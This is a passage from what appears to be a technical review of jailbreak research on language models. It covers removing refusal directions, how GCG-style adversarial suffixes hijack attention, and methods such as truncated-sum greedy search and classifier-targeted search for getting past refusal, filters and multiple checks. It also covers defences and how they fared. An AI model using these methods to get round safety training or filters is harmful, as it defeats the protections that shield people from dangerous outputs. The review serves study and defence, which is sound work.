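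The researchers found several such directions. Removing any one of them broke more refusals than removing a random vector, though each new direction was less effective than the one before. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with every extra direction they removed, and removing four or more worked better than removing the averaged direction. But removing several averaged directions taken from different layers did not help. The averaged direction must therefore miss some of the model's refusal-related information. The number of independent mechanisms is less certain, because the researchers trained every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated using the averaged direction.

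An attacker can also influence one of these extra directions through text alone. Wollschläger and colleagues gave GCG a second goal of suppressing the first independent direction. The resulting suffixes greatly weakened that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing it directly did. But the search also kept its usual goal of eliciting a compliant opening, so suppression may not have caused all of those successes.

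### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using 32 prompts that should be declined and 32 that should be answered. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities. Averages of only 32 prompts are noisy, which lowers the cosines, but noise alone would not produce this grouping.

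Adding the directions had much more uniform effects. The researchers built a test set on which the unaltered models refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts. Adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. One direction produced statements that the model is not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or legal warnings.

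This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it appears, because the directions' effects can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, although directions from the non-safety categories took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception on Qwen-7B, where it left the refusal rates almost unchanged at 50% and 47%.

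The removal results are more informative. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model answered after one direction was removed. The mixed direction comes from prompts pooled from all 11 categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
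| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is also a single vector, but it works far better than most of the category directions, even though it is roughly their average. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each category direction consists of a common part and a part of its own, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The common part then makes up half of each direction's squared length, so removing one direction removes only half of the common signal. In the average of all 11, the separate parts largely cancel, so removing that average removes $11/12$ (92%) of the common signal.

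The low figures for the safety category are puzzling, however, because Joad and colleagues also write that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse while leaving refusal rates of about 30% to 50% in the non-safety categories. A collapse is hard to reconcile with 1.8% on Gemma unless the test pool contained very few safety refusals.

To look for components shared by the 11 refusal directions, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active during many kinds of refusal, and others during only one or a few. When the researchers rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal features, the average cosine with the original was between 0.85 and 0.97. The directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of partly shared features.

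Mistaken refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusals, appear to be more varied. Maskey and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating a sentence with alarming content. Removing the direction for harmful requests cut harmful-request refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. A correction tailored to each task eliminated the over-refusals and reduced harmful-request refusals only to 30%. This separation would be hard to achieve if over-refusal used exactly the same direction. The two directions had a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17, so they partly overlap.

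The finding that over-refusals span more dimensions comes from counting the dimensions needed to describe 80% of the variation among states. This count reflects everything that differs between prompts, such as the task and topic, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the decision to refuse uses. The study was also small, with 48 over-refusals and 75 harmful-request refusals in the main dataset, and the researchers ran each evaluation once.

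### How suffixes change the state

Arditi and colleagues also looked at what an adversarial suffix does inside a model. They ran Qwen-1.8B on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with a suffix that worked, and with random suffixes of the same length. The model's internal state just before the reply was strongly aligned with the refusal direction when there was no suffix or a random one, but with the working suffix the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

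The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend mainly to the request. With a successful adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped. The analysis covers only one suffix on one small model, but it suggests that the heads gather less information from the harmful request, so less of it reaches the positions where the model prepares its reply.

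The suffix may work without making the model treat the request as harmless. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which suffixes hardly changed a direction that represents harmfulness. Both findings could be right if a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse.

Li and Liu repeated part of this analysis with a suffix from their own attack. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the suffix lowered the state's projection onto the refusal direction by 1.96 on average, compared with 0.77 for a random suffix. They also removed the direction without adding a suffix.

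| Model | No change | Direction removed | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2% | 11% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 60% | 52% |

On the 7B model, removing the direction was enough to make most attacks succeed. On the 0.5B model, the suffix succeeded more than twice as often as removal, so it must have done something besides suppressing this direction. Li and Liu suggest that the suffix also pushed the model towards an affirmative reply. They measured the 2.5-fold shift only on the 0.5B model, where removing the direction had a much weaker effect, so we can't infer from the size of the shift how much of the attack's success it caused.

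Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) provide much broader evidence about attention in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 741 requests. In 1,000 of the successful attacks, they stopped different parts of the later text from attending to the suffix. Almost every attack failed when they did this to the template tokens just before the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they did it to the reply.

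Without information from the suffix, the model might fail to produce a compliant opening, so Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with one and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks. In the reverse experiment, they took 300 failed attacks and replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

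To measure how strongly the suffix controls these positions, they split a layer's attention output $y$ into the contributions $y_i$ of individual earlier tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big) \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

Suppose the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request $(1, -1)$. Their sum is $(4, 0)$, so the suffix's dominance is 0.75 and the request's is 0.25. In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreak instructions.

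Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The trend remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't merely a result of success changing the model's state. When they changed GCG's objective to reward attention to the suffix, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

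A prompt can move a model's internal state away from the refusal direction without adversarial optimisation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions. Llama-3.1-8B often refused some of the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. At layer 11, the model's activations had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction on the open questions it refused most often, and about 0.035 on the multiple-choice versions, close to the value for harmless questions.

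When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that most favoured an answer letter, the probability of a typical refusal opening rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Refusal returned only slightly, and the results on Qwen3-8B were weaker still, but the findings suggest that strong pressure toward a particular kind of output can compete with refusal, whether it comes from an exam format or an adversarial suffix.

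### Attacks that target the direction

If a jailbreak only needed to move the model's state off the refusal direction, GCG should work well when it optimizes for this directly. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by replacing GCG's usual loss with the squared reading along the refusal direction, either at one layer and position or averaged over all layers and positions. Each search ran for 200 rounds, and three judges scored the replies.

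| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Target the direction at one place | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Target the direction everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Remove the direction directly | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues emphasise the 91% and suggest that refusal is spread across the network, because targeting the direction everywhere worked better than targeting it in one place. The order reverses under HarmBench, although 4% and 1% are too close to rank the two methods. The phrase list also counted 39% of the replies as successes even without an attack. The table therefore shows that the suffixes changed the wording of the replies, but gives almost no evidence that they produced harmful answers.

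Removing the direction directly produced harmful answers, so it matters in this model. The suffixes may have failed because they didn't lower the reading enough, or because they disrupted other parts of the state that the model needs to answer. The search was also short, since ordinary GCG scored 0% on HarmBench here, while Arditi and colleagues cite 34.5% for GCG on the same model when it optimises a suffix for each request.

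*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, found a similar gap between judges. It used GCG to search for suffixes that reproduce the internal states caused by adding a chosen vector. This worked well for a vector that makes Gemma-2-2B answer in German. The vector succeeded on 90% of 30 prompts, and suffixes that imitated it succeeded on 87%.

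Suffixes that imitated a vector pointing away from refusal avoided refusal phrases on 91% of 22 harmful requests, but HarmBench classified only 27% of the replies (6) as harmful. The vector itself avoided refusal phrases on 82% of the requests, and HarmBench classified 50% of the replies (11) as harmful. The vector's results also differ between the two measures, which explains part of the suffixes' larger gap. The imperfect imitation probably adds to it.

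Cakar and colleagues tested a faster attack on three Gemma 3 models. Judged by checking responses for refusal phrases, it succeeded 58% of the time on the 1B model, 34% on the 4B model and never on the 12B model. They suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions. But the attack aimed for a compliant opening and never used a refusal direction, and they did not measure the models' internal states. They also ran a limited search and acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of Gemma's very large vocabulary from those of its safety training. The search could therefore have worked less well on the larger models even if their geometry is the same as that of the smaller ones.

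Direct interventions are better evidence about the effect of model size. When Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from Qwen-72B, the success rate on HarmBench was 78%, almost the same as the 79% on Qwen-7B. Refusal could still be more complex in the larger model, as the cone results suggest, but size alone did not prevent one direction from having a very strong effect.

### One direction, a cone or several mechanisms

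The claim that one direction controls refusal describes well what an intervention can do, but it is less convincing as an account of how models represent refusal. With a system prompt, Llama 2 still refuses many harmful requests after the direction is removed, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing other directions together breaks more refusals. The cones confirm that many directions affect refusal, but a single readout could account for them.

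A final readout fed by several mechanisms explains more of the results. Some mechanisms might detect particular kinds of harm, others might detect missing information, and all might contribute to a common signal. Removing that signal would suppress many refusals at once. The separate mechanisms would explain the independent directions and the differences in wording. The choice between two opening words is close to a linear readout at the final layer (see the last section), so the open question is how the earlier mechanisms combine.

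The effects of removing several refusal features may not simply add up. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" refusal features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones, much like the backup paths described earlier. Wollschläger and colleagues tested combined removals, but they measured success rates, which could rise steadily whether or not the effects add up.

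A better test would measure the refusal gap after removing each of two independent directions separately, then together. If removing both reduced the gap by much more than the sum of the separate reductions, each direction probably compensates when the other is removed.

None of the experiments described here measured how the shifts caused by individual suffix tokens combine. A similar experiment could connect this geometry to greedy search by recording the reading along the refusal direction and the refusal gap, for each token alone and for several together. If the readings added up but the changes in the gap did not, the interactions would have to come from the rest of the state or from later processing. If the readings showed diminishing returns, competition for attention would be a likely cause, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the most widely effective suffixes tend to dominate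 attention.

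## Which changes to a model could defeat greedy search in theory?

A developer can stop greedy attacks by making them require too much computation or by removing the structure that lets single-token changes lead to a working suffix. Widening the refusal gap or randomly altering prompts mostly increases the computation required. Requiring an attack to pass many checks at once, or hiding every sign of partial progress, can remove the structure, although an attacker may recover it by searching on a different score. These arguments assume that token effects are additive or have diminishing returns, which nobody has established for refusal.

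### A wider refusal gap

The simplest change is to train the model to prefer refusal more strongly. If training adds a constant to the refusal gap but doesn't change how much each added token reduces it, greedy search picks the same tokens in the same order but needs more of them.

On Llama-3.2-1B, Li and Liu measured a median gap of 0.8 logits before safety training and 12.7 after it. The token with the highest score closed 2.1 logits on the trained model. If effects were additive and every token closed that much, the attacker would need one token for the first gap and seven for the second. With a vocabulary of 100,000, greedy search would take 700,000 trials instead of 100,000. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the gap as long as the attacker has equally strong tokens to add, and faster once the remaining tokens are weaker.

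A wider gap takes more tokens to close when each added token has less effect than the last. In the earlier model of an attention head, the request has weight 10, each suffix token has weight 2, and the reading falls from 6 towards 0 as the suffix takes a larger share of the attention. A fall of 3 takes 5 tokens, a fall of 4.5 takes 15, and a fall of 5.4 takes 45. No number of tokens produces a fall of 6, so a model that could be broken only by a fall that large would be safe from every suffix of this kind. Greedy search would still find the best suffix of any given length, but that suffix would not lower the reading enough.

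Developers can also place a fixed safety reminder in every prompt. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) explains that a submodular score remains submodular over the remaining items once some items are fixed. If the score is submodular over the reminder and the suffix tokens together, the suffix tokens therefore still have diminishing returns, and none of them adds more to the score with the reminder present than without it.

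### Random changes to the prompt

Another defence randomly deletes or replaces parts of each prompt before the model reads it. Let $f_r(S)$ be the attack score of suffix $S$ after random change $r$. The attacker now wants a high average,

$$F(S) = \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(S)], \qquad F(u \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(u \mid S)].$$

If every $f_r$ has diminishing returns, so does $F$, because a weighted sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is submodular. Likewise, an average of additive scores is additive.

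Suppose the gap is 6, each token closes 2, and the defence deletes each suffix token with probability 0.1. A three-token suffix works only if every token survives, which happens 73% of the time. A four-token suffix works if at least three survive, which happens 95% of the time, so one extra token undoes most of the protection.

The attacker should average the reduction in the gap rather than count successes. In this example, one or two tokens never succeed, so counting successes gives the search no guidance for its first two picks, while the average reduction rises by 1.8 with every token.

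Randomness does increase the number of runs needed to estimate that average. If individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and two candidate tokens differ by 0.5 logits on average, the attacker needs about 32 runs per candidate for the difference to be twice its standard error. A difference of 0.25 logits requires about 128 runs per candidate. Testing all candidates under the same random changes can reduce these numbers, because much of the noise then cancels.

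Small mistakes in choosing tokens only slightly weaken greedy search. If each of $k$ picks comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best available gain, the score promised by the 63% guarantee falls by at most $k\varepsilon$. With 20 picks and errors of up to 0.05 logits, the reduction is at most 1 logit.

### Limits on which tokens the attacker may use

Banning particular tokens gives greedy search fewer tokens to choose from, but it keeps the same guarantee relative to the best suffix that can be built from the remaining tokens. The ban protects the model only if those tokens are too weak to make the attack succeed.

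Rules about combinations weaken the guarantee. For scores with diminishing returns, allowing only one token per position already lowers it from 63% to one half. In 1978, Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey showed that greedy search reaches at least $1/(p+1)$ of the best score when a solution must satisfy $p$ matroid rules. A second rule, such as a limit on how many tokens may come from each alphabet, therefore lowers the guarantee to one third.

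Even when token effects are exactly additive, greedy search can miss the best suffix if a filter bans repeated tokens. Suppose token X adds 3 to the score in position 1 and 2 in position 2, while token Y adds 2 in position 1 and nothing in position 2. Greedy search puts X in position 1. If repeats are allowed, it also puts X in position 2 and gets the best possible score, 5. If repeats are banned, it has to put Y in position 2 and scores 3, although "Y X" would score 4.

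A filter that accepts only fluent text creates a different obstacle, because fluency isn't a matroid rule. Such a filter can defeat some greedy methods while barely affecting others. An attacker changing "New York" to "Los Angeles" one word at a time has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If the filter rejects both, the search is stuck even if "Los Angeles" has a much better score. Building from left to right avoids this, since "Los" is a reasonable start to a phrase. Li and Liu's search draws candidates from the model's own likely next tokens, which keeps most of its suffixes far more fluent than GCG's.

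### Several checks at once

Suppose that a model complies only if a suffix gets past $m$ separate checks, and let $f_i(S)$ be the amount by which suffix $S$ lowers the reading of check $i$. If every check needs the same reduction, the attacker wants to maximise the smallest one:

$$\max_{|S| \le k} \; \min_i f_i(S).$$

*Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem for sensors that must perform well under several possible objectives, such as detecting different kinds of outbreak. It proves that even if every $f_i$ is monotone and submodular, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score unless P = NP.

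For example, suppose each check has a list of tokens, any one of which switches it off completely. Let $f_i(S)$ be 1 if the suffix $S$ contains a token from list $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each $f_i$ has diminishing returns, because a second token from the same list adds nothing. The suffix's score is the smallest $f_i$, which is 1 if the suffix switches off every check and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether $k$ tokens can switch off all the checks is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. A method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best score would have to find a suffix that scores 1 whenever one exists, because 1 is the only positive score, and so it would solve hitting set.

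The same paper also gives a way around the problem. If each check needs a reduction of $c$, the attacker can replace the minimum with a truncated sum:

$$g_c(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min\{f_i(S),\, c\}.$$

A monotone submodular score stays submodular when capped, and the sum of the capped scores, $g_c$, is also submodular. This sum reaches its maximum, $mc$, exactly when the suffix gets past every check. The attacker can therefore build the suffix greedily using $g_c$, which increases with progress on any unfinished check.

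The cap stops the search from working on only one check. Suppose two checks each need a reduction of 4, each copy of token D lowers the first by 3, and each copy of token E lowers the second by 2. A search on the plain sum would add D forever. With the cap, a second D counts for only 1, so the search picks D, E, E and D, which gets past both checks with the fewest possible tokens. The truncated sum also solves the earlier two-check example, where greedy search on the higher reading got stuck.

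The price is a longer suffix. For scores with whole-number values, Krause and colleagues showed that their method matches the best score available with $k$ items while using at most

$$\Big[1 + \ln\Big(\max_u \sum_i f_i(\{u\})\Big)\Big]\,k$$

items. Suppose there are ten checks and no single token lowers their readings by more than 20 in total. The factor is about 4, so if five well-chosen tokens can get past every check, the greedy suffix needs at most 20. With 100 checks and a maximum total of 200, it needs at most 31. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a substantially smaller factor, under standard assumptions about hard problems.

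*Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) extends this approach to scores that only roughly have diminishing returns, to items with different costs, and to searches that examine a random sample of candidates each round. A suffix search would probably need at least the first extension.

To use the truncated sum, an attacker needs a separate reading for each check. An attacker with the weights can compute every number in the network, but the checks aren't labelled, so the attacker has to find them first. The independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found might serve as rough substitutes for the checks. If a company runs the checks on its own servers and returns only a refusal or an answer, the attacker can't compute the sum.

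A model that combines its checks smoothly may also reveal progress by itself. For example, if two readings both start at 2, their smooth maximum $\ln(e^{x_1} + e^{x_2})$ is 2.69. Lowering one reading to 0 reduces it to 2.13, although the ordinary maximum stays at 2. A greedy search could detect that change. A developer would need a much sharper maximum to hide it.

Even without the truncated sum, the hardness result doesn't mean that greedy search usually fails. *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) tested plain greedy search on choosing which people in a social network should start spreading a message so that it spreads well under several possible models of influence. Greedy search performed about as well as the truncated-sum method and took less time.

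The number of checks also matters. For two monotone submodular scores, *Robust monotone submodular function maximization* gives a greedy algorithm with a guarantee close to the usual 63%. A developer who adds one filter to a model's own refusal has only two checks, so they can't rely on the general hardness result.

### Checks that pull in opposite directions

Truncated sums work only if adding a token never lowers a score. *Structured Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) proves that without this condition, guaranteeing any positive fraction of the best score is NP-hard, even when the attacker can use any number of items. The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Each item stands for a variable, and including the item makes the variable true. The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" becomes a check that gives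 one point for including item 1 and one for leaving out item 2. The attacker has to score at least one point on every check, which is the same as satisfying the formula.

Every check in this proof is additive, so the combined problem can be hard even when tokens have additive effects on each check, if a token that helps with one check hurts another. Such conflicts seem plausible in practice, since an unusual token might weaken refusal but be more likely to trigger a fluency filter. A developer could look for checks that conflict like this. However, the proof concerns formulas chosen to be hard, and a handful of conflicting checks could still be easy to pass together.

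A filter that deletes the most damaging tokens also imposes many checks at once, because the suffix has to work whichever tokens are removed. If the filter removes 3 tokens out of 20, there are 1,140 possible deletions. *Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) notes that the number of score evaluations the truncated-sum method needs here grows exponentially with the number of deletions. Another algorithm guarantees 38.7% of the best score, but only if the number of deleted items is small compared with the square root of the number chosen.

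The attacker needs neither method when the tokens' effects simply add up. Suppose that three tokens are worth 3, 2 and 1, the suffix has two positions, and the filter always deletes the stronger token. Any single token scores 0 after deletion, so a greedy search on the final score has no basis for its first choice and might start with the weakest token. A search that ignores the filter picks the tokens worth 3 and 2, which leaves 2 after deletion, the best possible result.

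### Hiding partial progress

Researchers who defended image classifiers in the 2010s often tried to hide the gradient from attacks. An image attack usually makes many small changes to the pixels in the direction of the gradient. With gradient masking, the gradient is zero, random or misleading, so the attack fails even though harmful changes to the image still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masking the gradient. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and others passed the image through so many steps that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks fully defeated six of the seven, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the other, reducing it to 55%.

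The attacks used a substitute to recover the gradient signal. Suppose a defence cleans up an image with a function $g$ that has no useful gradient but changes the image very little, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if $g$ returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Against random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, much as a suffix search can average its score.

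The other two defences in the study trained the classifier on attacks instead of hiding the gradient. Under attack, the first classifier was 47% accurate and the second 15%, with the attacks allowed changes of different sizes. Neither defence came close to full protection, but the first did make the classifier harder to fool.

Masking gradients would hinder GCG less than attacks that rely on gradients alone, because GCG checks the true loss of each swap. It would not hinder random swapping, which doesn't use gradients. To stop both GCG and random swapping, a developer would have to flatten the loss so that no single swap changes it until the suffix works.

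A model could add up token effects internally, comply if the total reaches 6, and otherwise give exactly the same refusal. Three tokens worth 2 each would make it comply, but the output would not change after the first or second. An attacker with the weights could still run a greedy search on the internal total, which rises from 2 to 4 to 6.

Other substitutes include the model's activation along a refusal direction, the attention the suffix receives, and the loss of a similar model, such as the weakened versions of the target that Wang and colleagues used. A substitute has to be related to actual success, though. Suffixes that targeted the refusal direction often removed refusal phrases without producing harmful answers.

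Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking that a developer can look for. Two are that random search succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and that allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker. The second sign is less reliable for suffixes, because a suffix attack has to leave the request in place, while an image attack with no limit can replace the whole picture. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence isn't masking gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the usual checklist misses some cases of masking, and they focus on defences that inject noise. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also warns that it is hard to tell whether a defence has removed attacks or only made them harder to find.

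### What hardness proofs can guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt for an arbitrary model is NP-hard. Their proof builds a small neural network that evaluates a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations. For each clause, the network counts how many of the three are true and caps the count at 1. The loss is minus the sum of these capped counts, so some input satisfies the whole formula exactly when the lowest achievable loss is minus the number of clauses.

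The theorem is about finding the exact optimum on networks whose weights are chosen to encode a hard formula. It doesn't show that prompts for trained language models are hard to find. Even on the constructed network, a good result can be easy to find. If each clause involves three different variables, a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 87.5% of them on average. An attacker who needed only 80% would succeed almost immediately, and jailbreakers often don't need the best possible result either.

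For reliable protection, a developer would need a problem that is hard on typical instances, as in cryptography. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that relies on such a problem. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Successful attacks still exist, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked, but an attacker with realistic resources couldn't find them without breaking the signature scheme.

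Signatures are hard to use against jailbreaks. A signature shows that nobody has altered an input since a trusted party signed it, but a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt and would be asking the trusted party to sign the attack. Signatures are better suited to defending against prompt injection, because a system could sign the user's instructions and leave text from a web page unsigned. This defense would still depend on the model obeying only the signed text.

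Garg and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If attacks exist but efficient attackers can't find them, and the inputs are easy to generate, then the classifier yields problems in NP that are hard on average. A model that was safe only because its attacks were hard to find would therefore have to contain something like a cryptographic puzzle. Nobody has shown that ordinary safety training creates one. A model that judges requests by their meaning probably judges many similar texts similarly, which would tend to let a search make progress through small changes.

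Cryptography can also help the attacker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs models for which no fast filter can recognise harmful prompts. The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long, unavoidable series of computations to solve. The attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

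If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, including slow ones. The same is true of a related construction in which the attacker and the filter both know the model's public key. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. The results show that no filter can protect every possible model, but they don't measure how well filters protect the models people use.

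### Stopping greedy search without removing the attacks

The models in those proofs could be immune to greedy search. If one of them refused every harmful request except those hidden in valid puzzles, swapping tokens would yield no useful signal, because a nearly valid puzzle would do no better than random text. Someone who knew the construction could still write a working prompt without searching.

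To remove the attacks themselves, a developer has to ensure that no permitted input gets past refusal. Widening the gap between refusal and compliance does this only if no permitted text can close it, and limiting tokens does it only if the limits rule out every text that works. A failed greedy search is weak evidence that either condition holds, because it follows one path and tests only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

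Other searches can succeed where changing one token at a time fails. If progress requires changing two neighbouring tokens at once, a search could test every pair from a shortlist of 1,000 tokens at all 19 neighbouring pairs of positions in a 20-token suffix. This would take 19 million trials, about 74 times as many as a typical GCG run, which is feasible but takes far more compute. On the social network task, an evolutionary search that changed whole populations of solutions beat both greedy search and the truncated-sum method when it had more time.

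People don't have to search one token at a time either, as the hand-written prompt that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Someone writing a role-play chooses hundreds of tokens together for their meaning, so the prompt can work even if no single token would have helped alone.

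## How have real defences fared against greedy and adaptive search?

Most of the defences described here did well in their original tests but failed when researchers attacked them harder. A few recent ones have held up better, though against limited attacks. A defence that lowers an attack's success rate may have removed the structure that greedy search needs, or it may only have made the search need more compute. The attack may also have been optimising a score that has little to do with success on the defended model, in which case an attack with a better objective would still succeed. Success rates alone rarely show which of these happened, but a second test with a new search often narrows it down.

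### Retraining on known suffixes

The simplest defence against a harmful suffix is to train the model to refuse requests that contain it. Li and Liu tried this on two sizes of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each model on four of their suffixes, along with harmless examples, and held back four others from a different search method. Then they ran their search again on the retrained models. The arrows show rates before and after retraining.

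| Test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the suffixes used in training | 88% → 32% | 88% → 0% |
| Success of the held-out suffixes | 83% → 63.8% | 30.5% → 1.5% |
| Success of a fresh search after retraining | 56.2% | 0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5% → 8% | 0% → 1.7% |

The small model mostly learned to resist the suffixes it had seen. The 7B model also resisted the held-out suffixes and the fresh search, and it refused few harmless requests.

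The fresh search is the most important of these tests because an attacker with the weights will search the retrained model. The held-out suffixes date from before the retraining, so they can't reveal weaknesses that it created or left elsewhere. On both models, the new search's candidate tokens for the first position overlapped by only about 5% with those from before the retraining, so a test that used only old suffixes would have missed nearly all of the new candidates.

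The 0% on the 7B model is still weak evidence that no working suffix exists. Li and Liu's search considers only fairly likely tokens, and it finds all eight suffixes with about 1/125 of the computation of one GCG search. They also tried only one training configuration, which gave opposite results on the two models. The training may have generalised better in the larger model, or this configuration may have suited it better.

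Measuring the refusal gap and the effects of individual tokens before and after retraining would be more informative. If the gap had widened while the token effects stayed the same, the retraining would mainly have increased the amount of search an attack needs.

### Filters on prompts and replies

A filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks suspicious text. One common kind measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

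$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Li and Liu's suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's.

They tested a perplexity filter on prompts and, separately, Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier on the model's replies. The table averages results over 13 models and counts an attack as successful if any of eight suffixes worked.

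| Suffixes | No filter | Perplexity filter | Reply classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Li and Liu | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter stops GCG by detecting its unusual suffixes, not by making them ineffective against the model. Even random characters usually passed, because they have lower perplexity than GCG's suffixes. The result also depends on which model computes the perplexity. With GPT-2, GCG still succeeded on 13.9% of requests. Li and Liu did not rerun GCG with a penalty for unusual text, so these results describe an attack that was not designed to evade the filter.

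The reply classifier lowered all three success rates by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points. It checks only the reply, so making a suffix more fluent doesn't help it get past the classifier. However, the results varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-72B, the classifier reduced the success rate of Li and Liu's suffixes only from 37.9% to 30.4%. Their main judge counts a reply as a success if it complies and stays on topic, so some of the replies that got through may have been too mild for Llama Guard to flag. Llama Guard may also have missed some harmful replies.

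An attacker can also search against a classifier, since it too is a neural network. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new GCG-style search algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a written safety policy. The best existing method got it to pass 19 of 40 harmful requests as safe, and the best new one got it to pass 32.

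The older algorithms failed because they fitted their suffixes too closely to one request. Each method developed its suffix on a single request, where the leading older methods reached lower losses (0.01 to 0.03) than the best new algorithm (0.13). On the 40 other requests, their losses rose to between 0.91 and 1.23, while the new algorithm's rose only to 0.23. Even when a suffix fools the safeguard, the jailbreak can still fail because the model behind it may refuse.

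### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

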